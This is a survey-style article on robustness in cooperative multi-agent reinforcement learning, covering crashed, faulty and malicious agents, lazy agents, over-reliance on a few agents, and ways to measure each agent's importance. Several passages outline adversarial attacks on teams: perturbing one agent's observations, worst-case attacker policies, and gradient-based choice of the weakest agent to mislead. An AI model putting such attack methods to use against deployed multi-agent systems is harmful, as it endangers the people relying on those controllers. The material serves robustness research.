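# Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Malicious or Faulty Agents, and the Problem of Relying on a Few

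## Cooperative teams and the ways an agent can fail

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. It suits tasks in which many devices share control. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives traffic signals, self-driving vehicles and the interacting parts of a factory as examples.

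Cooperative teams usually learn in a simulator where no agent ever fails. After deployment, a sensor may break, a motor may jam or an intruder may take over one of the agents, and the others keep acting as though their teammate were doing its part. The damage depends on how much the team relies on that agent. A team is over-reliant when a few agents influence its result much more than the task requires. Such a team can still do well in every test where all its agents work as intended.

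### A team of four traffic lights

In a simple example, four agents each control a traffic light at one corner of a city block. The *state* $s$ is the position and speed of every car and the colour of every light at one moment. No agent has access to the full state. Agent 1 has only its *observation*, such as the length of the queues at its own junction. It then picks an action, green for north–south or green for east–west, and the four agents' choices form the *joint action* $a = (a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$. With two options per light, there are sixteen joint actions.

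All four agents then receive the same reward $r$, for instance minus the number of cars waiting anywhere on the block, so a light with empty roads still scores badly if its neighbour has a jam. Each agent's *policy* $\pi_i$ is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. In most designs the rule uses past observations as well as the present one, because one observation of a queue does not show whether it is growing. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the formal version, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

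The team's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value, and a block with ten cars waiting at every step forever has a return of −100.

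The *team value function* $Q$ applies the same sum to one decision. It gives the return to expect if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow their policies from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{state } s \text{ and joint action } a \text{ at step } 0\,\big]$$

Suppose the lights' usual joint action has a value of −60, and the value drops to −100 if light 4 alone shows green to the wrong road. The difference of 40 is how much the team loses when one agent takes one wrong action and the other three act as usual. Most ways of measuring or limiting a team's dependence on a member start from differences like this.

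### Training together, acting alone

A central controller could treat the block as a single machine and choose the joint action. But the number of joint actions doubles with each added light, so a grid of 25 junctions has more than 33 million. The controller would also need a constant working link to every junction. Each light could instead learn by itself, but its surroundings would then keep changing for reasons it cannot observe, because its neighbours are learning too. Sunehag and colleagues tried both approaches on two-player maze tasks. Their centralised learner sometimes produced one active player and one "lazy" player, whose attempts to learn had only hindered the first.

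The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use anything the simulator offers, including the full state and every agent's observations. After deployment, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the idea, and he includes any method that trains with information the agents will later lack. But agents form their expectations of one another in training, and once deployed they may be unable to tell when an expectation no longer holds. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, blame this for the steep losses when one agent malfunctions.

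To act alone, each light needs a score for its own actions, yet the only reward belongs to the team. Value factorisation solves this by splitting the team value into individual ones. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, use a plain sum:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. Training compares the sum with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts all the individual networks to reduce the difference. If the four lights' values are −20, −10, −15 and −15, the team value is −60. If each light picks its highest-valued action, the four choices together maximise the sum, so the lights don't need to communicate to choose. The individual numbers have no meaning on their own, because adding 5 to one light's values and subtracting 5 from another's changes neither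 the total nor any decision. Amato therefore calls them utilities rather than values.

A sum is a narrow mould. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe at length, replaces it with a small neural network that mixes the individual values, under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

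QMIX requires that the team value never fall when an agent's individual value rises, which is enough to make each agent's own best action part of the best joint action. The mixing network meets this requirement because its weights are never negative. A second network computes those weights from the full state, so a traffic light's value can count for more in one traffic situation than in another. Both networks are used only during training. The same paper introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and has only local information, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. QMIX beat VDN on SMAC, especially in the harder battles, and SMAC became the usual test for cooperative agents.

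QMIX still fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does at the same moment. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues showed this in *Weighted QMIX* (2020) with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The team earns 8 if both choose the first action, loses 12 if only one does, and earns 0 otherwise. QMIX's closest possible fit to these payoffs values the best joint action at −12, so the team chooses a combination that earns 0. Work on this problem continues, for example in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The other large family of methods keeps the team value undivided and gives each agent its own policy network, guided by a *critic*, a network that estimates the value during training. MAPPO and MADDPG are the best-known examples.

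### Four kinds of failure

A *faulty* agent departs from its trained policy unintentionally. A *malicious* agent takes actions that someone has chosen in order to lower the team's reward. An agent of either kind is *compromised*.

A crash looks like the mildest failure. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) models it by giving each agent a set probability of crashing at the start of an episode. A crashed agent either stands still or moves at random until the episode ends. In one experiment, two agents on a ten-by-ten grid had twenty steps to press two buttons. Agents trained with QMIX each went straight to the nearer button. When one crashed, the other pressed its own button and then wandered, because it observed only its own position and had never needed to press the second button. After training with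 crashes, the surviving agent pressed both.

Random action does a different kind of harm. A dead traffic light is at least predictable, but one that flips between phases at random also disturbs its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues saw this in StarCraft battles, where a unit moving at random disrupted the otherwise sensible behaviour of a healthy unit next to it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists actuator errors, lost communication and power fluctuations among the causes of random action.

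In worst-case action, light 4 takes the actions that harm the team most. A greedy attacker takes the action with the lowest $Q$ under the team value function at each step. A stronger attacker trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with the team's loss as its reward, so it can do less damage now in order to do more later. Worst-case action is also useful for modeling accidents, since a team that withstands it should withstand any fault of the same size and length.

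In the last kind of failure, the agent's policy is intact but its input is corrupted. Light 4 applies its trained rule correctly to a queue that does not exist. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a two-step way to cause this deliberately. The attacker first learns which action by the victim would hurt the team most, then computes a slight change to the victim's observation that makes the victim choose that action. The first step requires only querying the victim's policy and running the environment, while the second requires enough access to the victim's network to compute the change.

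Even when every agent works as designed, the environment can also differ from the simulator, for instance when cars brake more slowly than they did in training. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends VDN and QMIX to that case. Its method prepares agents for the environment that is worst for the team as a whole, which may not be the worst one for any single agent.

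### How often and how many

Failures come in degrees, and one formula covers the range. A compromised agent follows a harmful policy $\hat{\pi}_i$ with weight $\varepsilon$ and its own policy with the rest:

$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \varepsilon\,\hat{\pi}_i + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_i$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the agent is healthy, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it always follows the harmful policy, which can be random or worst-case. For a single decision, if light 4's wrong phase lowers the team value from −60 to −100, the expected value at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−100) = −68. Over many steps the losses compound, because each wrong phase leaves longer queues for the next decision.

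*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) defines the attacker's budget, $\varepsilon$, as the probability that the attacker is in control at a given step, and proves an upper limit on the loss for a given budget. An attacker who is rarely in control can therefore do only limited harm. This limit offers some reassurance about intermittent faults, but not about a light that has jammed permanently.

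Experiments also have to set how many agents are disturbed. Li and colleagues gave either every agent an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or one agent an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. With four lights, the first setting produces an average of 0.4 harmful actions per step, and the second produces 0.2, all from the same light. Zhao and colleagues capped the number of crashed agents during training at the crash rate times the team size. For ten agents and a crash rate of 10 per cent, the cap is one crash, which excludes the roughly one quarter of random draws that have two or more.

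Other limits apply to the number of time steps at which an attack can occur. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker may alter the joint action at most $K$ times, and a counter tracks how many attacks remain. As long as the attacker's policy stays fixed, the team faces an ordinary cooperative learning problem in a harder environment, so ordinary methods apply. Mguni and colleagues let only one agent fail at a time, and either penalize the attacker for each failure or limit it to a fixed number.

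Some limit on the attacker is necessary, since no policy can work on a block where all four traffic lights are hostile all the time. The limit also shapes the attack. An attacker penalized for each failure it causes saves failures for the moments that matter. In a simulated road network, Mguni and colleagues found that the failures clustered at intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave. As the penalty approaches zero, the attacker can strike everywhere, and teams that train against it may become so cautious that they do worse in normal operation.

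### Robustness and resilience

Li and colleagues distinguish *robustness* from *resilience*, and criticize earlier work on multi-agent learning for using the two words interchangeably. If light 4 jams for ten minutes, robustness is how well traffic moves during those ten minutes, and resilience is how soon the queues clear after the repair. Their example is a city's power grid, which is robust if it keeps its voltage steady through sensor noise and small swings in demand and retains what service it can in an earthquake, and resilient if it recovers after a blackout.

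Both are returns in the sense defined above. For robustness the disturbance $u$ acts throughout the episode. For resilience the episode begins in the state $s_u$ in which the disturbance left the system, and nothing further goes wrong:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s_u\right]$$

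Some team policies recover from almost any starting position but fail under persistent noise, because small errors keep causing them to choose the wrong action. Others cope with steady noise but fail when they start in an unusual state that they never met in training.

Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control, with thirteen kinds of disturbance. Teams that cooperated better in normal conditions also tended to be more robust and more resilient under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Part of the link may arise because robustness and resilience were both measured by the reward a team earns rather than the reward it loses, which favours teams that already earn more. The more important finding for anyone choosing a defence is that robustness to wrong actions was a poor guide to robustness to false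 observations, and holding up when every agent was slightly off was a poor guide to holding up when one agent was badly off. A claim that a team is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of failure and the number of agents affected.

### False information during learning

All these failures occur after a team has finished learning. A separate literature deals with agents that send false information during learning, in networks with no central trainer. Each agent sends its value estimates or network weights to its neighbours and combines theirs with its own. A false report corrupts what the honest agents learn, and its effects can last after the agent that sent it is gone. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which each agent works in its own environment,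 so a bad agent can harm others only through its messages. Engineers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may depart from the agreed procedure in any way.

The standard protection is to discard extreme reports before averaging. Suppose four honest agents report 8, 9, 10 and 11, which average 9.5. If a fifth agent lies and reports 1,000, the average rises to 207.6, and a liar who knows the other reports can set the average to any value. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three. Here it drops 1,000 and 8, and the result is 10. If the liar reports −1,000 instead, the result is 9. Whatever the liar reports, the result stays between 9 and 10. Two liars can defeat this by both reporting high values, because only one of them is dropped, so the number of reports trimmed from each end has to match the number of liars expected.

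The liar can still shift the result by up to half a unit in either direction, and trimming can also lead one agent to use a neighbour's report while that neighbour ignores the first agent's. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, note that earlier methods of this type in general get only close to the best values. Their method reaches the best values exactly, but assumes a weaker threat, in which every agent is honest and the attacker can corrupt at most $F$ messages in each round of communication. Agents relay their neighbours' reports as well as their own, and each accepts a figure only if at least $3F + 1$ matching copies arrive by different routes (four copies if one message per round can be corrupted). The method needs a densely connected network and much more traffic between agents. In a sequel, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent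 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lee and Panagou extended the idea to agents that learn with critics. Both papers rely heavily on the assumption of honest agents, since earlier work had shown that exact learning is in general impossible when the agents themselves may lie.

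## How a team comes to depend on a few agents

When light 4 alone showed green to the wrong road, the value of the traffic team's joint action fell from −60 to −100. *Single-agent influence* is the largest change of this kind that one agent can cause while the others' actions stay the same:

$$I_i(s,a) = \max_{a_i'} \left| Q(s,a) - Q\big(s,(a_i', a_{-i})\big) \right|$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $a_i'$ ranges over the actions agent $i$ could take. Each light has only two phases, so there is one alternative to check, and light 4 has an influence of 40. If every other light has an influence of only 5, the team depends on light 4 far more than on its neighbours.

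Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, base a training penalty on the same difference. The penalty allows up to $K$ agents to change their actions, and for $K = 1$ it equals the square of the largest influence in the team. Finding the most damaging group in a large team is much harder than checking agents one at a time, and *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this search as a separate problem.

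An agent's influence changes with the state. Light 4 may have an influence of 40 at rush hour and almost none at three in the morning. Because $Q$ counts future rewards, influence also includes the effects of how teammates respond from the next step on. A team can have an agent with high influence without being over-reliant on it, since in some tasks one agent has an important job under any policy.

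### Three sources of dependence

Some dependence comes from the *task*. One traffic light may control the only bridge into the block, or only one robot may have a gripper. In the three-action game that Rashid and colleagues used to show the limits of QMIX, either agent can reduce the team's reward from the best result of 8 to −12 by switching actions, an influence of 20. The agents can choose a joint action worth 0 instead, but one agent switching can still lower the reward by 12. Training can affect which joint action the agents choose, but it can't remove the dependence. Removing it requires changing the task, such as by adding a second bridge or a spare gripper.

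Dependence can also come from *learned credit*, when training rewards the actions of a few agents and leaves the rest passive. In a team of four delivery robots that could all do the job, only one might learn it and make every trip while the other three wait in the depot.

The remaining source is *behaviour*. An agent whose own work is minor can still matter if its teammates base their actions on what it does. Suppose light 4's junction is no busier than the others, but lights 1 to 3 have learned to turn green when the cars it releases usually arrive. If light 4 jams, the other three turn green for cars that aren't coming.

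### Two doors and two policies

A small task illustrates behavioural dependence. Four agents face two doors, and each can see which one is correct. Agent 1 moves first, and the other three move a moment later. The team's reward is the fraction of agents that choose the correct door. Under the policy "follow agent 1", agents 2 to 4 go to whichever door agent 1 chose. Under "use your own eyes", each agent goes to the door it sees to be correct. An agent that fails goes to the wrong door.

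| | Follow agent 1 | Use your own eyes |
|---|---|---|
| No agent fails | 1 | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| Agent 1 fails | 0 | 3/4 |
| One agent fails, chosen at random | 9/16 | 3/4 |

The 9/16 is an average over which agent fails, calculated as 3/4 × 3/4. If a follower fails, which happens three times out of four, the team still earns 3/4. If agent 1 fails, the team earns nothing.

When agent 1 moves, its influence is 1 under "follow agent 1" and 1/4 under "use your own eyes". Any policy that earns 1 when every agent works gives agent 1 an influence of at least 1/4, because a wrong choice by agent 1 loses the team at least that agent's quarter of the reward. So under "follow agent 1", the task accounts for 1/4 of the influence and over-reliance for the other 3/4. The two policies differ on this measure only if the other agents can react to agent 1's move. If all four chose a door at the same instant,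 changing agent 1's action with the others fixed would reduce the reward by 1/4 under either policy.

If each agent fails independently with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$R_{\text{follow}} = (1-p)\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}p\right), \qquad R_{\text{eyes}} = 1-p$$

At $p = 0.1$ these come to about 0.83 and 0.90. Ordinary training prepares a team for $p = 0$, where both equal 1. The reward then favours neither policy, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. If the sign on the door is small and agent 1 is large, following agent 1 is probably easier.

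### Why ordinary training allows dependence

*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) points out that most successful methods assume agents reliably carry out their chosen actions. The expected return depends on what happens when every agent follows the policy. An agent's influence concerns joint actions in which one agent departs from the policy, and a trained team rarely takes those.

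Exploration is a partial exception. Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes act at random, so their teammates do encounter a few mistakes. If each agent in the two-door task picked the wrong door 5 per cent of the time, an agent would earn about 0.036 more by looking for itself than by following. This signal is weak and fades as training reduces the random actions. A jammed agent also differs from an exploring one because it repeats the same mistake for the whole episode.

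The agents also adapt to one another. Once agent 1 is reliable, its teammates lose nothing by copying it, and once they copy it, they don't need to look at the doors. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. In its game, each of four agents observes the last actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action, and predicts what the others will choose. The team earns reward for correct predictions. The agents settled on fixed habits that made everyone predictable, instead of watching one another as intended. Agents that received no observations scored 8.94 or 9.23, depending on the type of network, while the best agents with observations scored 9.97.

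Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules. The best team's score fell from 9.97 to 4.80, even though its members could observe their neighbours and had a memory. They could have learned to use this information. The same kind of network learned to watch its partners when it trained from the start beside two that cycled through their actions from a random starting point, because no prior arrangement could work. Replacing half the team is a severe test, and the roles in this game are symmetrical, so the result shows that the agents depended on a shared habit and not on one leading agent. But as in the two-door task, the cause is that the agents ignored information they would need as soon as a teammate changed.

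*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) calls a strategy an "arbitrary handshake" if it works only when the partner responds in one particular way. The agents in that study learned the game more than their partners' habits. Agents trained together can develop such handshakes but don't always, and much depends on whether the task lets them rely on habit instead of what they observe.

### Lazy agents

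Dependence through learned credit has been known for longer, as the *lazy agent* problem. Sunehag and colleagues encountered it in their maze tasks and explain it with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. Suppose one player scores from half its shots and the other from a tenth. The team does worse when the weaker player shoots than when its partner does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and, without practice, never improves. The team then depends on one scorer, although both players might have become good.

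A single team reward makes this hard to correct. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes how a lazy agent receives more reward than its actions merit, so it has no reason to change. A diligent agent can act well and still receive a low reward because its partner acted badly, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions were good. Rewarding each agent only for its own results discourages laziness, but agents then gain nothing by helping each other and tend to become greedy.

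Value decomposition was partly meant to address this by giving each agent a separate estimate to learn from, but it doesn't always suffice. In a version of one maze task where two players easily block each other in a single corridor, Sunehag and colleagues still got a lazy agent when the players had separate networks. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues to attribute laziness to incorrect credit.

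Good results can hide a team's dependence on a few agents. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) note that a team can solve its task even when some members haven't learned to cooperate. To address this, they test for a causal relation between each agent's observations and the team's reward, and penalise agents for which there is none.

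*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides the state into an internal part, roughly the agents themselves, and an external part, roughly the world they are supposed to change. An agent is fully lazy if its action has no causal effect on the external part. A learned model estimates this effect by predicting the next external state for the action taken and for each alternative. The further the first prediction is from the average of the others, the larger the agent's bonus. The bonus helped most where rewards are rare, as in StarCraft battles where the reward depends only on winning or losing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks don't allow such a division and that an agent can be lazy in other ways. A footballer who keeps kicking the ball out of play would not count as lazy under this definition, because the kicks have a large effect on the external state.

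A lazy agent can still do harm. Single-agent influence measures the largest change an agent could cause, including damage. An idle footballer scores no goals but could still kick the ball into its own net. Laziness therefore makes a team depend on its active members for success while leaving it vulnerable to the passive ones.

The same pattern appears in language models that learn to solve problems in pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns. To measure the influence of a turn, they blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the probabilities for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or summarised what the planner had written, and its influence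 fell well below the planner's. The score on a set of mathematics problems dropped from 75.0 to 74.4. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6 but left the reasoning agent less influential than before training.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of this laziness to the training formula, which divides by the number of turns in a conversation, $T$, so each turn has a weight of $1/T$. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight, other things being equal. Lazy replies make conversations shorter, so training reinforces them more strongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bias also favours short conversations that fail. This seems mistaken, because each turn of a short failure also gets more weight, which should discourage it more strongly. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end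 it.

### One network for every agent

Many teams use *parameter sharing*, in which all agents run copies of one network. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this speeds up learning considerably, because each agent's experience trains all the others. Sharing also makes the agents interchangeable, so if two of them swap observations, they swap actions too. Any skill one agent learns, the others learn as well, so a working agent can in principle take over from a teammate that has failed.

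A team that shares one network but needs different roles can add each agent's number to the network's input, as Sunehag and colleagues did. But sharing a network tends to make varied behaviour harder to learn. According to *HyperMARL* (2024), a suspected cause is that updates that help one agent also undo what another has learned. Separate networks avoid this but need more computation and training data.

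Agents that share the same network can still have unequal influence. If the input includes the agent's number, the network can encode the rule "if you are not agent 1, follow agent 1". In the language-model experiment, the planner and the reasoner shared all their weights and differed only in their instructions, yet one of them became lazy.

Agents that share a network also share its weaknesses. Suppose a network has a 10 per cent chance of misreading an unusual sign on the door. On average, 90 per cent of agents go to the right door whether four agents share one network or use separate networks that err independently. But all four go to the wrong door one time in ten with the shared network, compared with one time in ten thousand with separate networks. An attacker who finds an input that fools one of the agents sharing a network can use it to fool the rest.

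Experiments with simulated robots also suggest that sharing one policy makes a team less robust. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added noise to the observations of teams that all performed perfectly without it. Teams with one shared policy either failed almost at once or declined rapidly. Teams with separate policies tolerated more noise and, in a difficult corridor task, still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at high noise levels. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) found a similar difference when two robots had to carry an uneven load through a gap. In these tasks, however, the shared network had to infer from its observations which robot it was controlling, so noise could make a robot act in the wrong role, a problem that agents with identical jobs don't have. The noise also affected the whole team rather than one member, but Li and colleagues, who tested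 both kinds of disturbance, list parameter sharing among the common practices that can reduce robustness.

### Specialisation and over-reliance

Following agent 1 was a defect only because the followers could see the right door for themselves. Suppose instead that agents 2 to 4 read the sign correctly 90 per cent of the time, while agent 1 always does. With no failures, the team earns 1 if they follow agent 1 and 0.925 if they read the sign themselves. If agent 1 fails with probability $p$, a follower is right with probability $1-p$, compared with 0.9 on its own, so following is the better policy as long as agent 1 fails less than one time in ten. Ordinary training sets $p$ to zero, so it favours following however small the gain. Followers who read the sign correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would still earn slightly more in training by copying agent 1, but copying would be the worse policy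 if agent 1 failed more than one time in a thousand.

Dependence is efficient when the team gains more from it in normal operation than it loses through failures. Some rewards call for specialists and others don't. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, compare the best reward a team can earn when its members may divide their effort differently with the best it can earn when all must divide it alike:

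$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}$$

The analysis covers team rewards computed in two stages, where the agents' efforts on each task determine a task score and the task scores determine the team reward. Under fairly general conditions, specialists do better if concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents raises a task score. If spreading the effort evenly never lowers a task score, specialising brings no gain.

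In a simple example, four agents share two tasks, and each agent has one unit of effort. Each task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If every agent splits its effort evenly, the reward is 1/2. If some agents work only on task A and the rest only on task B, the reward is 1, so specialisation raises it by $\Delta R = 1/2$.

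A team that needs specialists can still avoid depending on any single one. With two agents on each task, any one of them can stop and the team still earns 1. With one agent on task A and three on task B, the team also earns 1, but it earns 0 if the agent on task A stops. There are fourteen ways to assign each agent to one task with both tasks covered, and all of them earn the same reward in training. Six are two-and-two splits, and the other eight leave one agent indispensable.

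Tasks can also favour specialists because agents get in each other's way. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and serve soup. They estimate how much faster two cooks would be than one if each made whole soups alone:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

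$f_i$ is the share of the work in step $i$, and $s_i$ is 2 if both cooks can do that step at once and 1 if they can't. If half the work happens at a single pot, $S = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) \approx 1.33$. With a second pot, $S = 2$. The lower $S$ is, the more the cooks should gain by dividing the job, with one filling the pot and the other serving.

Across 3,200 kitchens, trained teams tended to specialise more where $S$ was lower, with a correlation of −0.49. About three quarters of the teams were mainly specialists. But as the number of possible situations grew, teams settled on specialist roles even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialist roles are easier to find because they require less exploration. This is evidence that training can produce more division of labour than a task requires. The experiments didn't include failures,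 but if only one agent in a two-agent kitchen ever serves and it stops working, the team can't deliver any soup, whereas a generalist left alone could continue more slowly.

Specialists can also keep a fallback. In the two-button task of Zhao and colleagues, the agents divided the labour well but wandered aimlessly after pressing their own buttons. Each could have headed for the other button instead. The episode ends as soon as both buttons have been pressed, so an agent that does this loses nothing if its partner is working, but ordinary training gave the agents no reason to learn it.

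## Finding the agents a team depends on

A team with a spare agent for every task and a team with one indispensable agent can earn the same reward as long as no agent fails. To tell them apart, a tester has to disturb the agents and measure how much reward the team loses, either by using a critic's estimates or by running the simulator.

### Changing one action in the critic

Measuring single-agent influence requires only a critic that takes the whole joint action as input, so the simulator doesn't have to run. For the four traffic lights, this takes five critic evaluations, one for the usual joint action and one for each light's other phase. For 100 agents with ten actions each, it takes 901, which is still very little computation.

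The result depends on how accurate the critic is. A trained team rarely takes bad actions, so a critic's value estimates for those actions are less reliable. Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a separate critic for testing. They kept the team's policies fixed, made the agents act at random some of the time, and fitted the critic to the rewards that followed. They then used it to attack one agent per time step in a StarCraft battle with eight agents. A VDN team won 42 per cent of its battles when the attack used the team's own value function, but only 6 per cent when it used the new critic. The difference was smaller for QMIX teams, and in one battle the attack worked better with QMIX's own value function.

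Gradients take even less computation. A gradient measures how fast a network's output changes when its input changes slightly, and a single calculation gives the gradients for every input. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) use gradients to choose which agent to mislead in teams that exchange messages. For each agent, they add up the sizes of the gradients for the messages it receives, then attack the agent with the largest total. An agent with large gradients is easy to sway but not necessarily important, so they also give more weight to actions that are much worse than the agent's best one by its own estimates. Combined with a careful choice of messages and timing, these techniques made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios they tried.

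### Removing or replacing an agent

A tester can avoid the critic's errors by running the same situation in the simulator with and without an agent and comparing the rewards. But few simulators allow an agent to be removed in the middle of an episode, so something has to act in its place.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three substitutes for an agent's actions: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, a game in which agents gather apples and must avoid stripping the trees bare, an agent's estimated contribution differed by 73 points on average between doing nothing and copying, although the whole team earned only about 450. Heuillet and colleagues recommend doing nothing, because agents that move at random do damage of their own by stripping trees and bumping into walls. That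 is sensible for measuring an agent's contribution, but an estimate of the harm a failure would do should include this extra damage. The substitute should then match the failure: doing nothing for a crash, random actions for an erratic fault, and the worst available actions for a malicious agent.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, make one copy of the simulator per agent at each time step. In copy $i$, agent $i$ does nothing while the others act as usual. The importance of agent $i$ is the average difference in reward:

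$$D_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - r_t^{-i}\right)$$

The computation needed for the measure grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In a foraging game where three agents had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the measure ranked them correctly. In another foraging task, a few agents did most of the work when each agent had its own network. These teams scored lower than teams with a shared network, though the comparison covers a single training run. The measure misses delayed effects because it compares only the reward of the step in which the agent idles. For example, the traffic team loses 40 points when light 4 shows the wrong phase, but most of that loss comes in later steps, as the queues build up.

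Detecting delayed losses requires longer runs, and testing every agent at every moment would take far too many of them. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead train a second policy for each agent that decides, at every step, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Training rewards these "masking" policies for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its usual level. The policies therefore learn to leave important agents' actions alone, so a low probability of replacement indicates that an agent is important.

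To check the rankings, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of the top-ranked agent at each step and divided the change in reward by the change from doing the same to a randomly chosen agent. A ratio of 1 means that a ranking is no better than chance. Masking scored highest on all seven tasks. On the largest, a StarCraft battle with 27 marines, the rival rankings, including one based on the individual values from methods like QMIX, scored close to 1 or lower. The test favours masking, which trains on the same kind of disturbance, but masking also did best when the chosen agent's observations were made noisy instead. In the 27-marine battle, reward then fell by 1.41 points, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 under the other rankings.

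These marines are identical units, but the important ones were on the flanks, where they spread out to half-encircle the enemy. In a football task, importance shifted during play from the ball carrier to the player running to receive a pass, and then to the shooter.

### Shapley values

Taking one agent away from a full team can hide what it contributes. In the earlier example of four agents split evenly between two tasks, any one of them can stop at no cost, so by this test none of the four contributes anything. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a shared payoff, avoids the problem by considering every smaller team that an agent could join:

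$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $S$ is any group that leaves out agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward $S$ earns on its own. If the agents join an empty team one by one in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average amount by which the reward rises when agent $i$ joins.

With two agents on each task, all four have a Shapley value of 1/4. If one agent works on task A and three on task B, the lone agent raises the reward from 0 to 1 unless it joins first, so its value is 3/4. The other three share the remaining 1/4 equally, at 1/12 each.

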